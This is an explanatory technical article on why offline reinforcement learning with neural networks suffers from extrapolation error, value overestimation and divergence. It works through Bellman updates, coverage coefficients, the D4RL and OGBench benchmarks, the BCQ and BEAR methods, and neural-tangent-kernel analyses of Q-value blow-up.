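# Why offline reinforcement learning with neural networks is fragile to distribution shift and corrupted data

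## Learning a policy from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose sequences of actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. Usually, the program learns by acting, observing how its surroundings change and what reward it receives, and adjusting its choices. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program cannot act while it learns. It has to learn a good policy, or way of choosing actions, from a fixed log of what another person or machine did and the rewards that followed. Neural networks make this approach attractive because they improve with large datasets, and many organisations already have large logs. They also make it fragile, because a network outputs a value for any action, including actions that never appear in the log, and a program that cannot act cannot check those values or whether the logged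 records are true.

### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Running a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

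Most methods in this field learn a policy through the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Knowing the best policy's Q-function is enough to recover that policy, which takes the highest-valued action in each state. Q-functions satisfy a recursive identity called the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next action. Under the best policy, the next action is the highest-valued one in the next state.

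The learner can use that identity for training. For each logged transition, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, it computes the Bellman target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards this target. The difference between the target and the current Q(s, a) is called the temporal-difference (TD) error. Training on targets that contain the learner's own estimate of the next state's value is called bootstrapping.

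Suppose γ = 0.9 and the log records that action a in state s earned a reward of 1 and led to state s′. Two actions are available in s′, and the learner currently values them at 5 and 8. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If Q(s, a) is 6, the TD error is 2.2, and a learner that moves halfway to the target raises the estimate to 7.1. If the second action is really worth 3, however, the best available value in s′ is 5 and the correct target was 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The update then raised an estimate that was already slightly too high, and the learner cannot detect the error from this calculation.

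Such mistakes die out when every state and action has its own table entry and the true probabilities are known. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard tutorial. The Bellman update is a contraction, so each full sweep over the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the estimates converge on the true Q-function. This argument requires correct updates to every entry, which a log rarely allows.

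### Fitting a network to its own targets

Tables are impractical when states are camera images or the joint angles of a robot. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that maps a state to a value for each action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) made the approach famous by training networks to play Atari 2600 games from raw pixels. Its algorithm trains on random batches of stored past transitions, a technique called experience replay. For each transition in a batch, the algorithm computes the Bellman target, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error.

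This resembles ordinary regression, except that the labels come from the network being trained, so every change to the weights also changes the labels. Many implementations therefore calculate the labels using values from a target network, an older copy of the Q-network that stays fixed between updates, for instance for 1,000 training steps at a time. This makes the regression more stable but adds no outside information, so errors in the copy's values still enter the labels. Levine and colleagues point out that these approximations break the assumptions behind the convergence proofs, although they cite evidence that large networks usually converge in practice.

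Deep Q-learning has to compare all the actions in a state, which is easy for a handful of joystick moves but hard when an action is a list of continuous motor commands. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison by using two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that outputs actions. Training alternates between them. The critic's estimate moves towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the actor would now take in s′, and the actor moves towards actions with high Q-values. Both steps use the critic's Q-values for actions that the actor outputs. In their pseudocode for the actor's step, Levine and colleagues warn against using the actions stored in the data.

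### Online and offline learning

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy keeps collecting new data. Many online algorithms are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from transitions that other policies produced, typically earlier versions of the current policy. Such an algorithm can run offline if its memory is filled with the log and no new transitions are collected, but it won't necessarily learn a good policy. The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy. It may be unknown, and it is often a mixture of several policies.

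The learner in the earlier example values an action at 8 when it is really worth 3. Online, the high estimate causes the policy to take the action. The rewards are lower than predicted, the new transitions enter the training data, the estimate drops towards 3, and the correction works its way back to Q(s, a). Offline, the same estimate makes the action look best, but the learner never gets to try it, so the estimate can stay at 8 for as long as training lasts. In the course notes *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu describes a loop in which values are inaccurate where the log has little data, policy improvement favours overestimates because it selects whatever has the highest estimate, and bootstrapping carries them to earlier states. The selection step matters because averaging would partly cancel errors in opposite directions, whereas taking a maximum picks out the upward ones.

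False records raise a similar problem. In online learning, new experience dilutes a wrong reward, and a replay buffer of limited size eventually discards it. In offline learning the log is fixed, so the wrong reward remains the same fraction of the data throughout training.

People accept this limitation because learning by trial and error is often worse. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where it is hard to use even a fully trained policy on patients and unacceptable to use a partly trained one, but hospitals already have records of treatments that physicians chose. In driving, trial and error is dangerous. In robotics it may be safe but slow, and a log lets a robot learn a new skill using all the data it recorded for earlier ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares this situation to that of an economist with observational data, who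 cannot change the choices that produced the data but still wants to learn a decision rule from it.

Plain methods, with no special protection against the loop described above, can do well on some logs. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system without such protection that learned effective robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further online practice still improved it considerably. How well such methods do depends a good deal on what the log contains.

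### Unlogged actions and unfamiliar states

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model trained on and the data it later receives. Levine and colleagues distinguish two points at which it occurs in offline reinforcement learning.

During training, the mismatch is in the actions. Every state in a Bellman target comes from the log, but the action a′ comes from the learner's current policy. If the log has few or no examples of that action in that state, the action is called "out-of-distribution", and the Q-network has to extrapolate its value. The resulting mistake in the value estimate, called extrapolation error, enters the next round of targets.

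In deployment, the mismatch is between the states the policy visits and those in the log. A policy that acts differently from the behaviour policy reaches different states, and may not have learned to act sensibly in them. This doesn't affect training, which uses only the log's states, but it can make the deployed policy perform poorly.

Levine and colleagues use a theorem from imitation learning to show how fast mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the learner is told the best action for every state in the log but still errs with probability ε on states like those. Over a task of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because a mistake can happen at any step and can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy keeps erring for the rest of the task. If the learner could also get correct answers for the states its own policy visits, the bound would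 grow only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. These are worst-case figures, and in many tasks a policy can recover from a mistake. The learner in the theorem has perfect labels and uses no value estimates, so fixing the Q-function would not solve this problem.

### Measuring coverage

How well does a log support a given policy? Theorists answer with the concentrability coefficient. Let d(s, a) be the share of its (discounted) time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the log that such records make up. The coefficient is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all states and actions. For example:

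- A policy spends 20% of its steps turning left at one junction, and 2% of the log shows that turn: the ratio is 10.
- The log never shows that turn: the ratio is infinite, however thorough the log is elsewhere.

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the coefficient cannot be below 1. When it is close to 1 for the best policy, the log is nearly a record of expert behaviour. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that simple imitation may be enough in that case.

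The size of the coefficient depends on which policies it has to cover. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes a single-policy version, which covers only one target policy, such as the best one, from a uniform version, which takes the worst case over all policies. Much of the earlier theory assumed that the uniform version was small. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains why this is unrealistic. In a game like Go, some policy can reach almost any position, and a log spread evenly over all of them would have very little data on each. If a log records a million state-action pairs equally often, a policy that spends a tenth of its time on one pair has a ratio of 100,000 for that pair. Single-policy coverage is closer to what real logs offer. Human driving data, for example, cover roughly the way humans drive. Methods that rely on single-policy coverage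 need some form of pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions for which the log has little evidence.

*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proved that without a limit on the coefficient, sample-efficient learning is impossible in general, even from otherwise benign data. In practice, the coefficient is more useful for proofs than for engineering, because computing it requires knowing which states the policy would visit, and the log may not contain that information.

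### Behaviour cloning and the benchmarks

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from a log, trains a network by supervised learning to predict the logged action from the logged state. It ignores rewards and estimates no values, so it has no Bellman targets that unlogged actions could corrupt. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it largely prevents distribution shift, which is fair for actions but, given the H² bound, too generous for states. Its main limitation is that it often cannot outperform the behaviour policy, which is a serious problem when the log comes from mediocre performers.

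Value-based methods can get past that limit by stitching. If one logged path runs from A to B and another from B to C, a learner with a sound Q-function can travel from A to C, even though no logged path does. Stitching is the main reason to learn values, and cloning is the baseline that shows whether learning them helped.

Many comparisons use D4RL, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built for the purpose. Each task pairs a log, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator that scores the finished policy. The most familiar tasks are three simulated walking or running bodies: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Their logs have names that recur throughout the literature:

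| Log | Where the data come from |
|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped partway |
| medium-replay | everything recorded during training up to the medium level |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data |

Other tasks involve mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen and driving.

Results appear as a normalised score: 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return). For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135, so a policy that averages 5,000 scores about 42.5. A score can fall below 0 or exceed 100. The source of the expert return varies by domain. For the walking bodies it is an agent trained online, for the simple two-dimensional mazes it is the hand-written controller that collected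 the data, and for the ant mazes it is an estimate of the maximum possible score. An average across these domains therefore combines scores with different reference points.

In the original tests, offline methods matched the behaviour policy on expert logs and beat it on weaker logs from trained agents. They did poorly on logs of undirected behaviour, where stitching matters most. Fu and colleagues also objected to the common practice of tuning an algorithm's settings by running it in the simulator, because this uses the online access that offline learning is meant to exclude, so they set aside separate tasks for tuning.

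*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a newer and harder benchmark, with 85 datasets for learning to reach arbitrary goals and 410 single-task variants with ordinary rewards. Recent work such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses the single-task variants to test standard offline methods. Results on the goal-reaching datasets are success rates in per cent, which are not comparable with D4RL's normalised scores.

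Its results are a good reason to keep cloning in every comparison. When a robot arm has to solve a button-pressing puzzle on a three-by-three grid, cloning succeeds 2% of the time, while a goal-reaching version of implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, succeeds 95% of the time. When a four-legged robot has to cross a medium-sized maze using only camera images, after training on a log of short path fragments, cloning succeeds 67% of the time and the same value-based method 2%.

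## Standard agents trained on another agent's log

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested whether Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), then a standard off-policy actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, could learn from another agent's log. Their main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward. One DDPG agent acted and recorded its experience, and a second trained only on that record. The second agent did much worse than the first, even when both trained on the same data.

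### Three logs, one algorithm

The experiment used three kinds of log, each of a million transitions:

- For the "final buffer" log, the acting agent trained with heavy random noise on its actions, which gave the log a wide variety of states and actions. A new agent with random initial weights then trained on the whole log.
- For the "concurrent" log, both agents trained side by side. The acting agent used a fifth as much noise and stored every transition in a shared buffer, and both agents learned from that buffer.
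- For the "imitation" log, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG from 15 random starting points, kept the best five agents as experts and had them record their behaviour. A new agent then trained on an expert's log.

During training, the offline agent was regularly run in the simulator only to compare its critic's value estimates with the returns its policy actually earned.

The offline agent did significantly worse than the acting agent on all three logs. Its value estimates were highly unstable on the final buffer, which should have offered good coverage.

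The most surprising result came from the concurrent log, where the offline agent fell far short of the acting agent in every trial, even though both had the same architecture, algorithm and data. The data were good enough to learn from, since the acting agent learned from them. But the offline agent's value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. The agents differed only in their initial weights and in which of them chose the actions. The acting agent could correct its own overestimates by trying the actions it overrated, but it had no reason to try the different ones that the offline agent overrated.

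The offline agent failed to learn even from expert data. On the imitation log, it soon drifted towards actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged rapidly. An expert makes few mistakes, so its log contains almost no examples from which the critic could learn that bad actions have low value. Behaviour cloning, which estimates no values, did best on this log.

Poor data can be easier to learn from if they are varied. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained DDPG on only 5,000 steps of random behaviour in two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. It learned both tasks because random actions were enough to cover such small problems.

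### Where extrapolation error comes from

Fujimoto and colleagues blame these failures on extrapolation error in the critic's values, which they trace to three causes.

Absent data is the simplest source of error. If the log has no record of an action in a given state or similar ones, the network's estimate of that action's value depends on how the network happens to generalise, and can be arbitrarily wrong.

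Model bias arises when the same action can have different results. The learner doesn't have the true probabilities of the next states, so it uses their frequencies in the log instead. If an action makes the robot fall half the time, but the log records it once, without a fall, every Bellman target for that action will be computed as if it were safe.

Training mismatch can occur even when the log contains the relevant data. The usual loss gives every record equal weight, so the network fits common situations best. If the log mostly shows a robot shuffling and the learned policy hops, the estimates are least accurate for the situations the policy reaches. Giving more weight to records of hopping helps only if the log contains some.

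Extrapolation error can occur without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrate it with a kernel method, which estimates an action's value by averaging over logged uses of that action in similar states. Their example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The only reward is 1, for taking a₁ in s₀. The best policy takes a₁ in s₀, which leads to s₁, and then a₀, which leads back to s₀. Suppose the log contains only those two transitions, a perfect expert record. Each action then appears once, so the method gives it the same value in both states. With γ = 0.99, those values are about 50.3 for a₁ and 49.7 for a₀, so the learned policy takes a₁ in both states and earns nothing in s₁. The method values both logged choices correctly but overestimates a₁ in s₁, which the expert never tried.

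Here the bad estimate affects only the final choice of action. In deep Q-learning and DDPG it also enters the Bellman targets.

### How errors of either sign become overestimates

Taking a maximum picks out upward errors even when the estimates are right on average. If two actions are both worth 10 and the estimates are 9 and 11, the maximum is 11.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a general version. Suppose m actions are equally good, and their estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C. The maximum is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example above, C = 1 and m = 2, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the excess. The excess typically grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, it averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is a third for two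 actions and about 0.82 for ten. An actor that outputs continuous motor commands has infinitely many actions to choose from.

Overestimation can happen even with perfect data. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate polynomial to the exact values of each of ten equally good actions at a sample of states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials, which passed through every data point, strayed further from the true values between the points and produced larger overestimates. Neural networks are also flexible, so they can overestimate in the same way.

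Double DQN uses one network to choose the next action and another to value it, so that a chance error in one has less effect. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this a partial remedy. With a fixed log, it is further limited because neither network has any evidence about the effects of unlogged actions.

Bootstrapping then compounds the excess. Suppose that in some state the logged action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, with γ = 0.99. Its true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Suppose also that an unlogged action has the same effect, but the network rates it 0.5 above the logged action at every update. The target uses the higher estimate, so each update changes the logged action's value from Q to 1 + 0.99 × (Q + 0.5). Starting from 100, the value rises to 100.495 after one update and about 131 after a hundred, and eventually settles at 149.5. A persistent error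 of 0.5 in the unlogged action's value thus causes an error of 49.5 in the logged action's value, even though the data for the logged action are perfect. If the overrating grew along with the estimate, the value might never settle.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that, in practice, value estimates are too high by different amounts for different states and actions, and that bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are worth reaching. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, it would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same.

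Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the accumulation as a recursion. Let Q* be the best policy's Q-function, and let ζₖ(s, a) = |Qₖ(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| be the total error after k rounds of Q-learning. Let δₖ(s, a) be the new error in round k, which is the distance between Qₖ(s, a) and the exact Bellman target that Qₖ₋₁ implies. Then

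ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)],

where the expectation is over the next state s′. Each round adds a new error to a discounted copy of the worst error in the next state. Training reduces δ directly only for logged states and actions, so the worst error will usually belong to an unlogged action. If δ never exceeds some level, the total error stays below that level divided by 1 − γ, which means 100 times the level when γ = 0.99. The looping state reaches this limit. Its unlogged action has a new error of 0.5 in every round, and its total error climbs to 50.

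To check whether the failure was overfitting, which more data would normally fix, Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on varying amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah. The returns were negative, on a task where D4RL's reference expert earns about 12,000, while the Q-values were large and positive. Adding samples did not close the gap between the Q-values and the returns. More expert records make the value estimates for the expert's own actions more precise, but they add no information about other actions.

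### How much is due to bootstrapping

Later experiments complicated this account. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. The offline agent again generally failed to learn properly from the acting agent's data. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. But the offline agent strongly overestimated values in only about 12 of the 57 games.

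They then trained both networks on the same Bellman targets, computed by the acting agent. This removed the overestimation, but the offline agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They also copied a partly trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on new data that the original collected. Although the copy started with a good policy and kept receiving data from that same policy, its performance rapidly collapsed in all but the easiest games. The collapse was just as bad when the copy learned by ordinary regression on observed returns, without bootstrapping.

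Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its root cause. A network that trains on a narrow set of actions generalises badly to the rest, and a small error about a rarely taken action can make that action look best. Their evidence for this is fairly strong. The offline agent did better, relative to the acting agent, when the acting agent took more random actions, and did worse after extra training on the same data. When 10–20% of the training data came from the offline agent's own actions, the performance gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

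A large and varied log can partly make up for the missing experience. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the final-buffer design on three simulated bodies and added TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. Offline TD3 clearly beat the DDPG agent that had produced the log. They also collected the full training history of DQN agents on 60 Atari games, with 50 million transitions per game. DQN with a newer optimiser, trained offline on these logs, reached a median of 112% of the fully trained online agent's score. In tests of log size on five games, a random tenth of the log was usually enough to match the online agent, but performance fell drastically with a hundredth. These results somewhat overstate offline performance, because they used the simulator to decide when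 to stop training, which a truly offline learner cannot do.

DDPG itself therefore caused much of the final-buffer failure. Narrow logs also cause problems for other algorithms. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained algorithms on Atari logs from a single partly trained policy, and many of the algorithms did worse than that policy.

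### BCQ and the restriction to familiar actions

The first fixes kept unlogged actions out of the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the log for a given state. To choose an action, BCQ draws ten candidates from this model, adjusts each one slightly with a second network, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. It does the same to choose the next action in its Bellman targets. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and weights the lower estimate by three quarters and the higher by one quarter, which penalises actions on which the two networks disagree.

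The number of candidates and the size of the permitted adjustment determine how closely BCQ follows the actions in the log. It amounts to behaviour cloning with one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and unrestricted adjustment.

The theoretical guarantee applies to a simpler version that stores values in a table and takes each maximum only over actions that the log contains in that state. It requires two main conditions:

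- The problem is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.
- The log is coherent, which means that every next state it records also appears as the start of another logged transition, unless the episode ended there. Logs of complete episodes satisfy this automatically.

Given these conditions and the usual ones on learning rates and sampling, the algorithm converges to the best policy that uses only logged actions. From any state in the log, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof works because one record is enough to know a deterministic transition, so a path made entirely of logged steps has no extrapolation error. In the looping state, the algorithm would ignore the unlogged action and settle at 100. In the two-state example, it would correctly take a₀ in s₁.

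The guarantee does not hold when results are random, because one lucky record can still mislead the learner. It also does not cover the neural version, whose generative model may produce actions that are not in the log.

In the experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every log, and its value estimates were stable. It learned from a log of 100,000 transitions in which an expert acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, and did much better than that expert. On expert data, allowing larger adjustments to actions lowered BCQ's performance and made its value estimates less stable, as one would expect if unfamiliar actions were the problem.

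Fujimoto and colleagues also tested training several Q-networks and having the policy choose actions on which they agreed. The values became stable with four or ten networks, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions.

### BEAR and the cost of caution

Kumar and colleagues objected that BCQ stays too close to the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy takes the best action 5% of the time, ten actions sampled from an accurate imitation of it will include the best action only about 40% of the time. BCQ will therefore often miss that action, however good its Q-function is.

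Bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR) constrains only the learned policy's support, the set of actions it has any chance of choosing. If the behaviour policy takes an action with at least some small probability ε, the learned policy may take it with any probability, including 100%. It may not take actions that fall below this threshold.

The theory behind BEAR shows what such a constraint gains and loses. Let Π be the set of permitted policies. Up to a constant factor, Kumar and colleagues bound the eventual gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value by

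γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · δ̄ + α(Π)/(1 − γ).

Here δ̄ is the average new error per round over the log's states, taking the worst permitted policy in each state. C(Π) is a version of the concentrability coefficient, computed over states for all permitted policies. The last term, α(Π), measures suboptimality as the most a learner can lose in one step by having to choose from Π.

Allowing more policies reduces α(Π), because the set is more likely to include a good one. It also increases C(Π), because some of those policies lead to states that the log barely covers. Changing ε shifts the balance between the two. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the goal is at the bottom left, but the behaviour policy usually heads for the bottom right. Ordinary Q-learning spreads large errors from rarely visited squares to well-covered ones. Estimating the behaviour policy's own values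 keeps the errors small, but that policy goes to the wrong corner. A support constraint confines most of the error to the poorly covered squares and still lets the learner find the goal.

The bound is too loose to predict performance. A second theorem limits C(Π) according to how often the log contains the rarest state that a permitted policy can reach. If that state makes up one record in a thousand and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows C(Π) to be nearly 100,000 times its value for the behaviour policy.

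BEAR's algorithm also differs from its theory in practice. It compares a few actions from the learned policy with a few from a model of the logged behaviour, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy. Keeping this distance small would force the two sets of probabilities to match if many samples were used, which is the restriction BEAR was meant to avoid. With four or five samples, the constraint mostly requires the actions to lie in the same region. Kumar and colleagues support this with numerical simulations on simple distributions, and they leave a sound method for complex action spaces to future work.

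They tested the methods on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant, with a million transitions in each log:

| Source of the log | TD3 without a constraint | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| random policy | often good | poor | better than the log's average |
| partly trained policy | far below BEAR | often close to cloning | best overall |
| near-optimal policy | fails | good, close to cloning | matches the near-optimal policy |

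Unconstrained TD3 did well on the random policy's log but failed on the near-optimal policy's. This fits the explanation based on unlogged actions, because a random policy tries all kinds of actions, while a near-optimal one avoids mistakes and so leaves a log without examples of bad actions. BEAR was the only method that learned from all three kinds of log, although its performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

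### What later methods kept

Newer algorithms have largely replaced BCQ and BEAR, but many still keep the learned policy close to the logged actions, a strategy that *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) calls common. TD3+BC does this by adding a behaviour-cloning term to TD3's actor. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a family of support-constraint methods that share BEAR's aim. One of them, EMaQ, computes its targets using the maximum Q-value among several actions sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead change how the critic learns.

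Overestimation from unlogged actions remains an active research problem. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) treat it as a central difficulty and reduce it by choosing target actions on which two critics agree more closely.

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) return to a method close to BCQ. Their actor only imitates the log, and a separately trained critic picks the best of several proposed actions when the policy runs. They argue that training an actor to maximize the critic's scores pulls it away from the data. In their measurements, 31% and 17% of the actions from two actors trained this way fell outside the region where a cloned policy usually acts, compared with 7% for the cloned policy itself.

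Even a simple critic can work well when it chooses among candidates that mostly resemble logged actions. On an OGBench puzzle, an ordinary Q-learning critic choosing among a cloned policy's proposals succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 28% for a version of IQL that trains the actor using the critic. But too many proposals can reduce success. On a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes, an IQL critic succeeded 5% of the time with one proposal, 77% with four and 62% with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the critic overrating some unlogged actions, which are more numerous in a larger set of proposals. With too few proposals, the cloned policy may not suggest a good action for the critic to choose.

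## Value estimates that grow without limit

In the looping state described earlier, the inflated estimates eventually settled, but such estimates often keep growing beyond any value the rewards could produce, sometimes until they are too large for the computer to represent. Extrapolation error starts the growth, but whether it continues depends on how the network generalises, because raising its estimate for one action also raises its estimates for others.

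### The deadly triad

Researchers saw value estimates grow without limit well before deep learning. In 1995 Leemon Baird built a small problem in which Q-learning diverges, with its weights growing without bound. As Rawat describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state, the training data sample the states uniformly, and a linear function with shared weights estimates the values. The example combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (shared weights in place of separate table entries), which Sutton and Barto later named the deadly triad. TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, also bootstrapped with function approximation, but its data were on-policy because it learned from its own games.

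*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an even smaller example. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. A single weight w produces both estimates, w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. If w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for both states is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Training on state 1 raises its estimate from 1 towards 1.98, which increases w. Training on state 2 lowers its estimate from 2 towards 1.98, which decreases w slightly. A learner that followed the process would spend nearly all its time in state 2, and w would shrink to 0. But if more than about 4% of the records come from state 1, w grows without limit.

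Deep Q-learning has all three ingredients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the success of deep Q-learning to experience replay and target networks, which made training stable enough in practice but did not remove the underlying instability.

### Self-excitation with one record and one weight

In the two-state example, records from state 2 keep the weight from growing. An action missing from an offline log has no such records to correct its value when it grows too large. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call the resulting feedback self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, and it can be shown with a single record.

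Let the estimate for the logged state and action be w, and let the estimate for the next state and the action chosen there be cw. In other words, the weight multiplies a feature of 1 for the logged pair and a feature of c for the next pair. The TD error is

e = r + γcw − w.

A training step with learning rate η changes w to w + ηe. This raises the estimate by ηe, but it also raises the target by γcηe. The new error is therefore

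e′ = [1 + η(γc − 1)] · e.

The estimate catches up with the target if γc is below 1. If γc is above 1, each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate, so the gap between them widens. With γ = 0.99, the threshold for c is about 1.01, so the gap widens even if an update changes the next pair's value only slightly over 1% more than the logged pair's.

Suppose r = 1, η = 0.1 and w starts at 0, which makes the first error exactly 1:

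| | c = 0.9 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| γc | 0.891 | 1.089 |
| error after 1 step | 0.9891 | 1.0089 |
| error after 100 steps | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| error after 1,000 steps | 0.00002 | about 7,050 |

With c = 0.9, w settles at about 9.2. With c = 1.1, w reaches about 79,000 after a thousand steps, even though the record is accurate and no return can exceed 100 when rewards are at most 1.

### The test for a whole log

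In a real network with many weights, training on one record also changes the predictions for others. Yue and colleagues measure this influence with the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′), which is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at inputs x and x′ with respect to its weights. After a small training step on x with error e, the prediction at x′ changes by approximately η · e · k(x, x′). In the one-weight example, k is 1 between the logged pair and itself, and c between the logged pair and the next one.

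Let X be all the logged state-action pairs, and let X* be the next states paired with the actions that the current policy would choose there. If the learning rate is very small and the chosen actions stay the same, the list of TD errors u changes at each step according to

u′ = (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X).

Here I is the identity matrix, and G is a table of kernel values between two sets of pairs. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors across the log that each training step multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The errors diverge if any eigenvalue has a positive real part, so Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue as their test. With one record and one weight, A is γc − 1.

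The matrix also shows what each part of the deadly triad contributes. When the data are nearly on-policy, X* resembles X, so A is close to −(1 − γ)G(X, X) and the errors shrink. In a table, updating one entry does not change the others, so the term with X* disappears. Without bootstrapping, the targets stay fixed, which also removes that term.

With a linear function, the errors grow exponentially. In a network with more layers, they grow even faster because larger weights also make the kernel larger. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the inverse of the error falls in a straight line, so the error becomes infinite at a definite step. Yue and colleagues tested this on a toy problem because values on D4RL tasks exploded too fast to capture. In the toy problem, an agent moves around a plane and all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero.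 A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted collapse at step 605. At that step, the values stopped being valid numbers and training broke down.

Most practical systems use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Once training diverges, Adam moves every weight by a nearly constant amount per step. The weights then grow in proportion to time, so the output of an L-layer network grows as time to the power L. On D4RL tasks, the value estimates of a three-layer network grew as the cube of time.

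The eigenvalue test also worked on D4RL. Yue and colleagues varied the discount factor in a version of TD3 and found that higher discount factors gave larger eigenvalues. Value estimates passed a million in the runs with positive eigenvalues. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue surged.

### Why chosen actions drift to the edge

In a real network, c can exceed 1 because of how the network behaves far from its training data. The most common type of network uses ReLU units, which pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones. Far from the training data, each unit stays either on or off, so the whole network behaves like a linear function, and a small change in its slope changes its output a lot. Yue and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network, the kernel between an input x and a scaled-up copy λx grows in proportion to λ. In their two-dimensional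 illustration, training at the point (0.1, 0.2) moves the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as it moves the prediction at the training point.

Motor commands usually have a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. When training raises the value estimates of logged actions, the estimates for actions at the edge of this range can rise even more, until an edge action has the highest estimate. The Bellman target then uses that action's estimate, so training raises the logged actions' estimates further towards the target. Each update raises the edge action's estimate the most, so the policy keeps choosing it.

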